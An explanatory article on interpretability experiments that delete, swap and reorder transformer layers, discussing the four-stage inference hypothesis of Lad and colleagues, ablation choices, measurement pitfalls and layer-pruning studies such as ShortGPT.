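# Deleting and swapping transformer layers to infer stages of inference

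## What a transformer layer adds, and how it can be removed or moved

Layer deletion and layer swapping are experiments on a trained language model. A researcher removes one layer or swaps two neighbouring layers, leaves the remaining weights unchanged, and compares the model's predictions before and after. The method is used in interpretability research, which studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) applied it to models of 12 to 48 layers, which kept most of their predictions without a middle layer but broke down without the first. From this pattern and some further measurements, the researchers proposed that a prediction forms in four stages. How far the pattern supports this proposal depends on what a layer does and what is lost when it is removed.

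### From text to prediction

The models discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind GPT, Llama and nearly every other current language model. A tokenizer first splits the input text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers per vocabulary item. This gives it one vector for each position in the text. Some models add a second vector that encodes the position. All these vectors have the same length (768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 model), which doesn't change from layer to layer.

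Each layer in turn computes a vector for every position and adds it to the vector already there. Researchers call the running total the residual stream because, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, a layer adds to its input rather than replacing it. The usual reference for this view of transformers is Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

A layer, also called a block, has two parts. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. Each of its heads assigns weights to the current position and all earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of transformed copies of their vectors, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, also called the feed-forward network, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function,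 and multiplies the function's outputs by a second matrix. Those outputs are the activations of the layer's neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) expresses the MLP's output as a sum with one term per neuron, where each term is a fixed vector scaled by that neuron's activation.

Write $h_0$ for the embeddings and $h_{\ell-1}$ for the residual stream on entering layer $\ell$. In the form that Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give, with the layers renumbered from 1, the layer computes

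$$a_\ell = \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})), \qquad \hat{h}_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell$$

$$m_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_\ell)), \qquad h_\ell = \hat{h}_\ell + m_\ell$$

The update of layer $\ell$ is the total that it adds: $u_\ell = a_\ell + m_\ell = h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$.

Norm is a rescaling step. The classic version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama models use a variant that leaves out the subtraction. A model with these equations is called "pre-norm" because it rescales only the copy of the residual stream that enters each sublayer, not the stream itself. Early transformers normalized after each sublayer instead. Pre-norm matters for moving layers because the residual stream grows with depth, as Csordás and colleagues observed in Llama 3.1 70B, and the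 rescaling brings a layer's input back to a standard size wherever that layer runs.

Some models, Pythia among them, compute the two sublayers in parallel:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1}))$$

Here the MLP does not receive the output of its own layer's attention heads, which first becomes available in the next layer. Removing a layer still leaves out one update.

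After the last layer, $L$, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one score, or logit, for each vocabulary item. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$h_L = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_L, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\,W_U)$$

The model does this at every position, so a text of a thousand tokens yields a thousand next-token predictions to compare.

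### Why a layer can go missing at all

Layers in an ordinary stacked network can't be removed or reordered this freely. Suppose layer A turns 300 numbers into 100 and layer B turns those 100 into 10. Without A, layer B receives 300 numbers, but its matrix accepts only 100. Running B before A fails for the same reason. Giving all layers the same width would fix the size mismatch, but B would still receive only A's output. Setting that output to zero would erase all information about the input, and passing A's input directly to B would give B vectors in a form it wasn't trained on.

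A transformer layer turns vectors of length $d$ into vectors of length $d$, and the skip connection, the term $h_{\ell-1}$ in the equations, carries everything that came before around the layer. If the layer's update is set to zero, the stream continues unchanged. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) cites 2016 work on image recognition by Andreas Veit and others, in which residual networks tolerated the deletion of layers even though their training had never dropped any, while convolutional networks without skip connections did not.

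Matching shapes guarantee that the altered model runs, but not that it still works correctly. *The Transformer Cookbook* describes an idealized case in which a transformer resembles a simple program. Each layer fills in certain entries of the vector once, and all later layers can use them. If layer 4 uses an entry that layer 3 fills in, that entry will be blank when layer 3 is removed or layer 4 runs first. If layer 4 uses nothing from layer 3, their order makes no difference. Trained models do not separate their intermediate results this neatly, so the effect of deleting or swapping their layers has to be tested by experiment.

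### Deletion, swap and replacement

The order of execution describes each intervention completely. For a model of five layers:

| Intervention | Order of execution | Input to layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 1-2-3-4-5 | stream after layer 3 |
| Deletion of layer 3 | 1-2-4-5 | stream after layer 2 |
| Adjacent swap of layers 3 and 4 | 1-2-4-3-5 | stream after layer 2 |
| Replacement of layer 4 by a copy of layer 3 | 1-2-3-3-5 | layer 4 does not run |

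Deletion means running the model with one layer's update set to zero. Other names for it are skipping, bypassing and zero ablation, and Csordás and colleagues write it as an assignment: the state after the skipped layer equals the state before it. It does more than strike one term from the sum. Layers 4 and 5 now receive a different input and compute different updates, so the final state is

$$h_5' = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + u_4' + u_5'$$

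and the change in the prediction mixes the loss of $u_3$ with whatever happened to $u_4$ and $u_5$ in consequence.

When two adjacent layers are swapped, both still run, but each gets an input it would not normally get. The intact model goes from $h_2$ to $h_2 + u_3(h_2) + u_4(h_2 + u_3(h_2))$, where the brackets show what each update depends on. The swapped model produces $h_2 + u_4(h_2) + u_3(h_2 + u_4(h_2))$ instead. Lad and colleagues paired every swap with a deletion of the layer that the swap delays, so they compared 1-2-4-3-5 with 1-2-4-5. As the table shows, layer 4 has the same input in both runs and therefore adds the same update. The runs differ only after that, when layer 3 either runs late or does not run, so the comparison measures whether running a layer late is better than skipping it.

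Replacement puts a copy of one layer's weights in another layer's place. The copied layer then runs twice and the replaced layer doesn't run, so the number of steps stays the same. Repetition, such as 1-2-3-3-4-5, makes the model longer and keeps every original layer.

Instead of setting a layer's update to zero, a researcher can replace it with the layer's average output over many inputs (mean ablation) or its output on some other text (resample ablation). The choice affects the result. If part of an update is the same for every input, later layers may rely on it, and zeroing removes it along with everything specific to the text. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing can push a model away from the activations that occur naturally, which undermines conclusions about the ablated component. Lad and colleagues nevertheless preferred zeroing over mean ablation, for consistency with the order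 of layers in their swaps.

### Measuring the damage

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which the altered and intact models rank the same next token first. It doesn't measure accuracy against the actual text, so an altered model that scores 100% still gets every token wrong that the intact model gets wrong.

KL divergence (for Kullback–Leibler) compares whole distributions. With $p$ for the intact model's probabilities and $q$ for the altered model's,

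$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

in bits. It is zero when the distributions are equal and grows most when the altered model gives very little probability to a token that the intact model thought likely. Exchanging $p$ and $q$ generally changes the value.

Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures how spread out a single distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. After an intervention, high entropy distinguishes a model that now spreads probability over many tokens from one that now concentrates it on a wrong token.

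Take a vocabulary of three tokens, "cat", "dog" and "fish", and two positions at which the intact model happens to give the same probabilities:

| | cat | dog | fish | Top token | KL from intact | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, both positions | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | cat | 0 | 1.30 bits |
| Altered, position 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | dog | 0.13 bits | 1.36 bits |
| Altered, position 2 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | cat | 0.28 bits | 1.58 bits |

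At position 1 the divergence is $0.6\log_2(0.6/0.4) + 0.3\log_2(0.3/0.5) + 0.1\log_2(0.1/0.1) \approx 0.13$. Top-1 agreement over the two positions is 50%, but the divergence is larger at the position where the top tokens agree. There the altered model's distribution is nearly uniform, with entropy close to the three-token maximum of 1.585 bits, and "cat" remains the top token by a probability margin of only 0.01. This is why it helps to report KL divergence alongside top-1 agreement.

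### Reading the residual stream

These measures apply to the model's output. Claims about stages also need some view of what the stream holds on the way there.

The logit lens applies the model's final output map to the residual stream after a middle layer $\ell$ to get a provisional next-token distribution, $\mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U)$. This is equivalent to deleting every layer after $\ell$. Belrose and colleagues found the method unreliable. It gives no plausible predictions on some models, such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and even where it seems to work, the same feature may take a different form at different depths. A vague reading at layer 5 can therefore mean either that the model has no prediction yet or that it has one in a form the output map can't decode properly.

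A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Ferrando and colleagues note that no definition is generally accepted, but that most authors mean something a human can interpret, such as the grammatical gender of a noun. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in the residual stream, and how far the vector extends in that direction shows how strongly the feature is present.

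Researchers can test for a property chosen in advance by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the residual stream at one layer and predicts a label, such as whether "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. High accuracy shows that the information is there in an accessible form, but not that the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained, without a predefined list of properties, to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then look at which texts activate a direction to guess what it stands for. They commonly train a separate dictionary for every layer, so they need a further test to tell whether a direction at layer 10 and another at layer 11 count as the same feature.

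### From damage to stages

If deleting or moving a layer badly damages a model's predictions, the rest of the model, as trained, depends on something that layer supplies at that point, though the damage doesn't show what it is. Light damage is harder to interpret. The layer may have added little that mattered to the prediction, or later components may have partly compensated by changing their output. Ferrando and colleagues list this compensation, known as self-repair, among the reasons it is difficult to determine a component's role from such interventions.

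Lad and colleagues had two existing pictures of depth in view. On the iterative inference hypothesis, every layer nudges the same running guess a little closer to the final prediction, and neighbouring layers overlap in what they do. On the circuit hypothesis, particular components have particular jobs and build on one another's results. A light effect from deletion fits more easily with the iterative picture, and a layer that nothing can replace fits more easily with circuits. Their proposal combines the two by dividing the depth of the model into stages, contiguous ranges of layers that each do one kind of work. The abstract of their June 2025 preprint presents this as "a framework"; in the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year, Lad and colleagues call it "a hypothesis". The stages are:

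1. Detokenization: the earliest layers combine each token with its near neighbours, so that the pieces of a word or a name come to represent one thing.
2. Feature engineering: the layers after that build up, step by step, features of the text that depend on its context.
3. Prediction ensembling: from around the middle of the model, many components jointly convert those features into plausible next tokens.
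4. Residual sharpening: the last layers suppress features that only add noise to the prediction, and so settle the final distribution.

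## Running the single-layer experiments and reading their results

The four stages began as an interpretation of damage curves, which show, for each layer, how much a model's predictions change when that layer is deleted or run out of order. Whether the curves support this interpretation depends on how Lad and colleagues produced them and on what the percentages in their abstract measure.

### The protocol

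In its 2025 form, the experiment goes as follows.

1. Choose trained models. The researchers took sixteen from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters (trained weights).
2. Load each model into TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting and altering transformers while they run, and rewrite the weights in a standard form that leaves the predictions unchanged.
3. Draw random sequences from the Pile, a large public collection of text, until they add up to one million tokens. Record the intact model's prediction at every position.
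4. Delete layer 1 and run the same million tokens again. Restore it, delete layer 2, and continue to the last layer.
5. Swap layers 1 and 2 and run the tokens again. Restore the order, swap layers 2 and 3, and continue to the last pair.
6. For every run, record the KL divergence from the intact model, the top-1 agreement, the entropy of the predictions and the loss. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.
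7. Score the altered models on three benchmarks with known right answers: HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and LAMBADA.

| Family | Developer and year | Models, with number of layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, 2019 | 124M (12), 355M (24), 774M (36), 1.5B (48) |
| Pythia | EleutherAI, 2023 | 410M (24), 1.4B (24), 2.8B (32), 6.9B (32) |
| Phi | Microsoft, 2023 | Phi-1 (24), Phi-1.5 (24), Phi-2 (32) |
| Llama 3.2 | Meta, 2024 | 1B (16), 3B (28) |
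| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba, 2024 | 0.5B (24), 1.5B (28), 3B (36) |

The sixteen models have 444 layers in total, so there are 444 possible deletions and 428 possible adjacent swaps. Lad and colleagues estimate that each type of intervention takes about eight hours per model, and it can run on a single NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics card. They also deleted attention and MLP sublayers separately, to see which half of a layer mattered at which depth.

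The rewriting in step 2 has three parts. The first moves LayerNorm's learned scale and shift into the matrix that follows it. The second subtracts the mean from each layer's output, which the next LayerNorm would do anyway. The third centers the unembedding matrix, which subtracts the same number from every logit at a position and so doesn't affect the softmax. None of this changes the effect of deleting a layer from a model with LayerNorm. However, Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, so anyone repeating the work on those models should check that the software skips the second part.

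The experiments use text from the Pile because EleutherAI trained Pythia on it and it also contains web text like that in GPT-2's training data, so neither family is tested on unfamiliar material. This reasoning is weaker for Phi, which Microsoft trained largely on textbook-style writing. Familiarity matters because a model's top two tokens could be closer in probability on unfamiliar text, and then even a small disturbance would change which one ranks first.

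### What stands in for the missing layer

Lad and colleagues chose zero ablation over mean ablation, an alternative that they credit to Belrose and colleagues. To see what each does to the next layer's input, split the update into an average $\bar u_\ell$, the same at every position, and a remainder $\delta_\ell$ that depends on the text:

$$u_\ell = \bar u_\ell + \delta_\ell$$

The next layer normally receives $h_\ell$. In the altered models it receives

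$$\text{zero ablation: } h_\ell - \bar u_\ell - \delta_\ell \qquad\qquad \text{mean ablation: } h_\ell - \delta_\ell$$

The two inputs differ by $\bar u_\ell$, a constant that has been present in the next layer's input throughout training.

Take a residual stream of only two numbers, which stand at (0, 3) before layer 3. The layer always adds 4 to the first number. It adds 1 to the second if the text is French and subtracts 1 if it isn't, and half of the texts are French. Layer 4 then receives:

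| | Stream entering layer 4 | Same vector at length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, French text | (4, 4) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Intact, other text | (4, 2) | (0.89, 0.45) |
| Mean ablation | (4, 3) | (0.80, 0.60) |
| Zero ablation | (0, 3) | (0, 1) |

The last column imitates the rescaling at the input to a sublayer. After mean ablation, layer 4 receives a vector that lies between the two it usually receives and carries no information about the language. After zero ablation, it receives a vector whose direction did not occur in training. Rescaling doesn't fix this, because it changes only a vector's length. Layer 4 may then produce nonsense for reasons unrelated to French.

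Mean ablation has its own weaknesses. The vector (4, 3) doesn't occur in the intact model either. The average also depends on which texts the researcher used to compute it, and on whether each position in the sequence has its own average.

The only reason Lad and colleagues give for preferring zero ablation is that it is consistent with the swaps. This consistency probably has a practical benefit too. In the order 1-2-4-3-5, layer 3 runs after layer 4. A researcher who wanted to replace its update with an average would have to decide whether to measure that average in the intact model or in the swapped one. Setting the update to zero avoids this choice.

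The choice of zero ablation over mean ablation affects how much we can conclude from the two main results. If predictions mostly survive zero ablation of a middle layer, the finding is conservative, because mean ablation is gentler and would probably have done even less damage. A collapse under zero ablation is harder to interpret, because it could come from losing the layer's computation or from losing a constant that later layers depend on.

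Research on pruning, the permanent removal of layers to reduce the compute a model needs, treats the unfamiliar input as a separate problem. In *Ghosted Layers*, Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026) attribute a significant loss of performance to the mismatch between what the next surviving layer receives and what it received in training. They correct the mismatch with a linear map, calculated from a small sample of text without further training, that reconstructs the difference the missing layers would have made. Mean ablation restores only the constant part of an update, while a linear map can also restore whatever part varies in proportion to the layer's input. Running both alongside plain deletion would therefore show how much of the damage remains after the constant and linear parts are restored.

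### Damage by depth

When Lad and colleagues deleted the first layer or swapped it with the second, the models failed completely. Their predictions had very high entropy, with probability spread thinly over much of the vocabulary rather than concentrated on the same token every time.

How large the numbers can get depends on the vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a completely flat distribution has an entropy of $\log_2 50257 \approx 15.6$ bits. The KL divergence of a flat distribution from the intact one is

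$$D(p \,\|\, \text{flat}) = \log_2 50257 - H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the intact model's entropy at that position. If the intact model had 3 bits of uncertainty, total flattening gives a divergence of about 12.6 bits. A model stuck on one wrong token can go well beyond that.

Deleting the first layer breaks the model, and so does swapping it with the second, even though the order 2-1-3-4-5 leaves no layer out. Running the first layer near the beginning therefore isn't enough. Either the second layer can't work on plain embeddings, or the first can't work on a stream that the second has already altered, or both. Lad and colleagues concluded that the first layer is better regarded as an extension of the embedding than as a normal layer.

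Swapping the last two layers of a Pythia model also led to very high entropy, whereas GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions after the same swap. The 2024 version of the paper drops this distinction when it discusses the last stage, and treats removing or moving the final layer as breaking models in general. The benchmark results in the 2025 version likewise show heavy losses at the first and last layers for most models, and the published abstract names "the early and final layers" as the most sensitive. For GPT-2's last layer, the curves for those four models are a better guide than these general statements.

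Deleting the last layer is also likely to hurt the prediction because only the output map follows it, so any error in the residual stream passes directly into the output. When a middle layer is missing, every later layer can still adjust its own update. Deleting the last layer amounts to a logit-lens reading one layer early, so the damage measures how much that layer changes the provisional prediction.

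Models tolerated both interventions well in the middle layers, and adjacent swaps disrupted them less than deletions did, so running a layer late was better than skipping it. In the 2024 version, this held for all the models tested, as measured by KL divergence. Lad and colleagues took this as evidence that some operations inside a model commute, meaning their order doesn't matter, but added that the point needs further experiments. A swap could also be harmless for other reasons.

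Lad and colleagues say their results match experiments from a 2021 study of the robustness of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Srinadh Bhojanapalli and others carried out that study. One of them was Andreas Veit, who also worked on the 2016 study of residual networks. This kind of tolerance therefore also occurs in models that process images, so an explanation that relies on words and word pieces can't account for all of it.

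GPT-2 models held up better than Pythia models overall. The researchers thought there were two likely explanations. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which blanks out random parts of the network at each training step and so discourages reliance on any single part. GPT-2 models also have fewer parameters per layer, so deleting a layer removes less. The paper's limitations section leaves the question open because the two families also arrange their attention and MLP sublayers differently. The 355M GPT-2 and the 410M Pythia allow a closer comparison, since both have 24 layers and they are nearly the same size. If the gap persists between those two, layer size can't explain much of it.

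### Benchmark scores

In HellaSwag, the model picks the sensible continuation of a short description from four candidates. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, mostly with four answer choices, and in LAMBADA the model supplies the last word of a passage. The scores showed the same pattern as the KL divergence, dropping sharply at the first and last layers and only slightly at the layers between.

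A broken model scores about 25% on a four-way multiple-choice test, because any ranking of four candidates puts the right one first about a quarter of the time. If an intact model scores 30% on HellaSwag, total failure lowers its score by only five points, and the curve looks flat however badly the model is damaged. On LAMBADA, a broken model can score close to zero, since it chooses from its whole vocabulary. Multiple-choice tests also compare the probabilities of only a few given answers, so a model can lose much of its precision about the next token and still rank the answers correctly.

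Robustness to larger interventions also depends on the task. *Transformer Layers as Painters*, which covers skipping and reordering many layers, describes robustness only for some classes of problems. For the single-layer benchmark results, the appendix captions both sets of curves as layer swaps, although one set presumably shows deletions.

### What the 72–95% counts

The best-known result from this work is that models retain 72–95% of their predictions. Lad and colleagues call this "prediction accuracy" in the abstract of the first version and "top-1 prediction accuracy" in the published one, as if it were accuracy on the true next token. In the body of the paper, they plot "relative accuracy", the fraction of predictions that are the same in the altered and intact models. This is top-1 agreement, and the 72–95% range most likely is too.

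Agreement with the intact model and retained accuracy can differ a good deal. Suppose the intact model is right at 50 of 100 positions, and the altered model agrees with it at 80, of which 45 are right and 35 wrong. At the other 20 positions, the altered model loses 5 right answers and corrects 3 of the 15 earlier mistakes by luck. It is now right at 48 positions, so it has kept 96% of the intact model's accuracy even though agreement is only 80%.

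In general, if the intact model's accuracy is $a$ and agreement is $s$, the altered model's accuracy $a'$ can lie anywhere in the range

$$a - (1-s) \;\le\; a' \;\le\; a + (1-s)$$

as long as both ends stay between 0 and 1. With $a = 0.5$ and $s = 0.72$, that runs from 0.22 to 0.78. Real results are unlikely to fall near either extreme, because predictions probably change most often where two tokens were close competitors to begin with. Agreement alone still can't fix the accuracy.

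Lad and colleagues also don't say which layers and models the range covers, and the figures appear only in the abstract. The 72% can't be the worst result for any single layer, because intervening on the first layer makes the model fail catastrophically. The range may describe only layers away from the ends. Alternatively, each figure may be an average over all layers of one model, which could hide a total failure. For example, a 12-layer model with 0% at the first layer and 90% at the other eleven averages 82.5%. The range also stayed the same when the study grew from eight models to sixteen, so either the added models all fell inside it or the numbers were carried over from the first version. The safest reading is that a typical deletion or swap away from the ends leaves most top-ranked tokens unchanged, but the exact bounds are unverified.

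Retaining 72% of its predictions doesn't mean that a model's generated text stays mostly the same. In the experiment, the altered model predicts each token of an existing text and always sees the correct words before it. When a model writes, it continues from its own output. If it always chose the top-ranked token and disagreements were independent, a model with 95% agreement would produce the same 20 tokens as the intact model about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$). At 72% agreement, the figure is 0.1%, though a different continuation isn't necessarily a worse one.

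An average over a million tokens can also hide where the changes fall, which Lad and colleagues list among their limitations. At 90% agreement, 100,000 predictions have changed. The layer did a little for everything if those changes are spread evenly, but if they are concentrated in, say, surnames or closing brackets, it may do a specific job that the average almost hides.

### How the claims changed between versions

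The work appeared in June 2024 as a preprint and at a workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference. That version still circulates, and it differs from the one published at NeurIPS in ways that matter for anyone citing the results.

| | June 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Lad, Gurnee, Tegmark | Lad, Lee, Gurnee, Tegmark |
| Models deleted from and swapped | eight (GPT-2 and Pythia) | sixteen |
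| Share retained | 72–95% | 72–95% |
| Effect of depth | more layers, more robustness | not in the abstract |
| Reach of the stages | "universal" | "observed across diverse model families and sizes" |
| Fourth stage | residual sharpening | residual calibration |

The 2024 version also used three Phi models for some measurements on neurons, which is why it mentions eleven models in places and eight in others. The new name for the fourth stage suits the evidence better because, even in the 2024 data, the entropy of some Pythia models' provisional predictions rose in the last layers, meaning the predictions became more spread out rather than sharper.

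Lad and colleagues stated in the 2024 abstract that models with more layers were more robust. This claim was the most open to challenge, because the only models in that set with more than 32 layers were the two largest GPT-2 models, which were also trained with dropout. Averaging across layers could also have made deeper models look more robust. If the first layer fails completely and every other layer keeps 90% agreement, a 12-layer model averages 82.5% and a 48-layer model 88.1%, although no individual layer of the deeper model is easier to remove. The later version includes one deep model from outside the GPT-2 family, the 3B Qwen model with 36 layers, but one is too few to settle the question.

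### What a replication has to report

The newest of the sixteen models came out in September 2024, and the largest is small by current standards. A repetition on newer or larger models can be compared with the original only if it includes the following:

- The exact model files and any rewriting of weights. Pythia, for example, exists in two editions, and the 2025 study used the one trained on deduplicated text.
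- The source of the text, the number of tokens and the length of the sequences. Positions near the start of a sequence have little context to work with, so short sequences can change the averages.
- What replaced the missing update: zero, an average or an output from another text. For an average, the texts and positions that went into it.
- A result for every layer and every adjacent pair, with the first and last kept out of any summary range or shown separately.
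- Top-1 agreement and accuracy on the true next token under different names, next to the intact model's accuracy.
- The direction of the KL divergence and the base of the logarithm. A value in natural units is about 0.69 times the same value in bits.
- Entropy before and after the intervention, at the same positions.
- For benchmarks, the intact score and the score of random guessing.
- For each swap, the deletion of the layer that the swap delays, on the same tokens.
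- The spread of results across texts and kinds of token.

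## Removing, reordering and repeating many layers at once

Single-layer results don't predict what happens when several layers change together. Suppose each of ten middle layers, deleted alone, changes a model's top-ranked token at 5% of positions. Deleting all ten together might leave 95% agreement with the original model if the deletions affect the same positions, or 50% if they affect different ones. If one layer can normally make up for the loss of another, removing both could do far more damage than either figure suggests.

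In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) skipped one to seven of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems for which it has to write out a solution.

| Layers skipped | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
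| Problems solved | 62% | 66% | 51% | 49% | 26% | 9% | 4% | 1% |

With one layer missing the score even rose slightly, probably by chance. With five missing, the model solved fewer than one problem in ten.

### Six ways to run the middle layers

*Transformer Layers as Painters*, by researchers at Sakana AI, Emergence AI and the Institute of Science Tokyo, tests the widest range of changes to many layers at once. The experiments mainly use Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, which has 24. BERT is an encoder, so each position can draw on the words on both sides, and people use the model to classify text rather than continue it.

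Every variant changes a window of layers around the middle of the model and leaves the layers near both ends unchanged. The researchers widened this window step by step from a single layer to nearly the full depth. The table lists the variants from least to most harmful and shows each one with a three-layer window in a seven-layer model.

| Variant | Order of execution |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | as for parallel, with the averaged result fed back in, three passes in total |
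| Random order | for example 1-2-4-5-3-6-7 (mean of ten shuffles) |
| Reverse order | 1-2-5-4-3-6-7 |
| Parallel | 1-2, then 3, 4 and 5 on the same input with their outputs averaged, then 6-7 |
| Skip | 1-2-6-7 |
| Copies of the centre layer | 1-2-4-4-4-6-7 |

Reversing the layers did less harm than skipping them, which extends the single-layer finding that running a layer late is better than leaving it out. Running them in random order did less harm still. The researchers point out that a full reversal is as far from the trained order as possible. It puts every pair of layers in the wrong order, whereas a shuffle leaves about half in the right order on average.

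To explain why looping helps, the researchers compare layers to painters who pass a canvas along a line. A painter of wheels may add nothing until someone has painted the body of a car, so she needs a second turn. The averaging step suggests a simpler explanation. If $M$ layers receive the same stream $h$ and the model averages their outputs, each of which includes $h$, the result is

$$h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} u_i(h)$$

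Averaging reduces each update to $1/M$ of its normal strength, and extra passes restore some of that strength. If this explanation is right, the best number of passes should grow in proportion to $M$, which is roughly what the researchers found for all but the widest windows. Adding the updates instead of averaging them would help separate the two explanations.

The ranking depends on how the researchers combined their tests. For Llama2-7B they used five benchmarks, rescaled each so that 0 was the score from guessing and 1 was the intact model's score, and took the median, so two of the five could fall to zero without changing the result. For most variants, scores fell most steeply on GSM8K and the ARC science questions. Running layers in parallel caused a gradual decline on every benchmark except GSM8K. In one example with only three layers in parallel, the model set up the right multiplications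 for a shopping problem but calculated 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 and ended with a total of 192.50 instead of 243.

The BERT scores may partly reflect retraining, because the standard evaluation trains the model briefly on each task, which lets the weights adapt to the altered order. The researchers therefore repeated the BERT tests with the model's weights frozen, training only a new output layer. Looped parallel sometimes beat the intact model in both settings.

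Llama2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters had similar curves when the researchers plotted the score against the fraction of layers skipped. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B. Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to reordering its layers. Pythia models were also more fragile than GPT-2 models in the single-layer experiments.

### A shared representation, but different work

The researchers concluded that the middle layers share a representation space but do different work in it. They inferred the shared space from the reordering results. A layer that runs out of order receives a stream unlike those it was trained on. If it couldn't use that stream, running it should be no better than skipping it, but reversing or shuffling the layers worked better than skipping them. The hidden states of the middle layers also have high cosine similarity to one another, meaning they point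 in similar directions, while those of the first and last few layers differ. In Llama2-7B, this grouping matched the split between layers the model could and couldn't do without.

The interventions are stronger evidence than the similarity scores, because two hidden states can look alike when they share one large component that has little to do with the text. The researchers treat low similarity as more informative than high similarity.

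Evidence that the middle layers do different work comes from replacing them with copies of the centre layer, which soon reduced performance to the level of guessing. If the layers all did the same thing, this replacement should have changed little. The result rules out interchangeable layers, but we can't tell from it how much they differ in what they do, because adding nearly the same update many times is itself damaging.

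These results support the four-stage proposal's separate beginning and end more than they support a boundary within the middle, where Lad and colleagues place both feature engineering and prediction ensembling. These two kinds of work could share one representation space, but the skipping, reordering and copying results don't show where one ends and the other begins.

### Choosing layers to prune

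Engineers who prune a model need to choose which layers to remove, and many possible combinations exist even for a small model. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, rank layers by a score called Block Influence. In the notation used so far, it is

$$\mathrm{BI}_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_{\ell-1}\cdot h_\ell}{\lVert h_{\ell-1}\rVert\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert}\right]$$

where the average runs over texts and positions. The fraction is the cosine similarity between the stream before and after the layer, so a layer that barely turns the stream scores near zero. Men and colleagues compute the score for every layer on a sample of books, then delete the layers with the lowest scores.

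A low Block Influence score doesn't prove that a layer is unimportant. If the stream is (10, 0) and the layer adds (0, 1), the score is only 0.005, but a later layer may depend on that second number. If the layer instead adds (5, 0), the score is zero even though the stream is now 50% longer.

The score also depends on depth, even before training. Men and colleagues show that in an untrained pre-norm model the norm of the residual stream grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers, while each new update stays about the same size. If every update had norm 1 and were orthogonal to the stream, adding one to a stream made of $\ell$ earlier updates would give a score of $1-\sqrt{\ell/(\ell+1)}$, which is 0.29 for $\ell=1$ and 0.016 for $\ell=30$.

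Even so, the method removes many layers with little loss in performance on some tests. The table gives results for Llama2-7B with nine of its 32 layers removed and no retraining.

| Test | What the model does | Intact | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | chooses among four answers to exam questions | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| BoolQ | answers yes or no about a passage | 71.6 | 74.7 |
| HellaSwag | chooses the sensible continuation | 71.3 | 53.0 |
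| XSum | writes a short summary | 19.4 | 0.67 |

The pruned model kept 86% of its score on average across thirteen tests. This average overstates how much ability the model kept, because the intact model already scored at about chance on some tests. It scored 33.0% on CMNLI, which has three possible answers, and 50.0% on WSC, which has two.

Men and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on a compressed copy of the same model. Removing nine layers raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell from about one in eight to about one in forty. The MMLU score barely changed, moving from 43.2 to 43.4.

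### How the measures part ways

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed one contiguous block at a time from seven models with 32 to 80 layers. For each block of a chosen length $n$, they measured the angle between the stream entering the block and the stream leaving it, at the last token of each text. They removed the block with the smallest angle, then briefly trained the shortened model on web text, a step they call healing. They also tried a cruder method, which was to remove the deepest layers except the last one and then heal the model. This did badly without healing, but nearly matched the angle-based choice with it. They took this as evidence that healing repairs the join between the remaining layers rather than teaching the model new facts.

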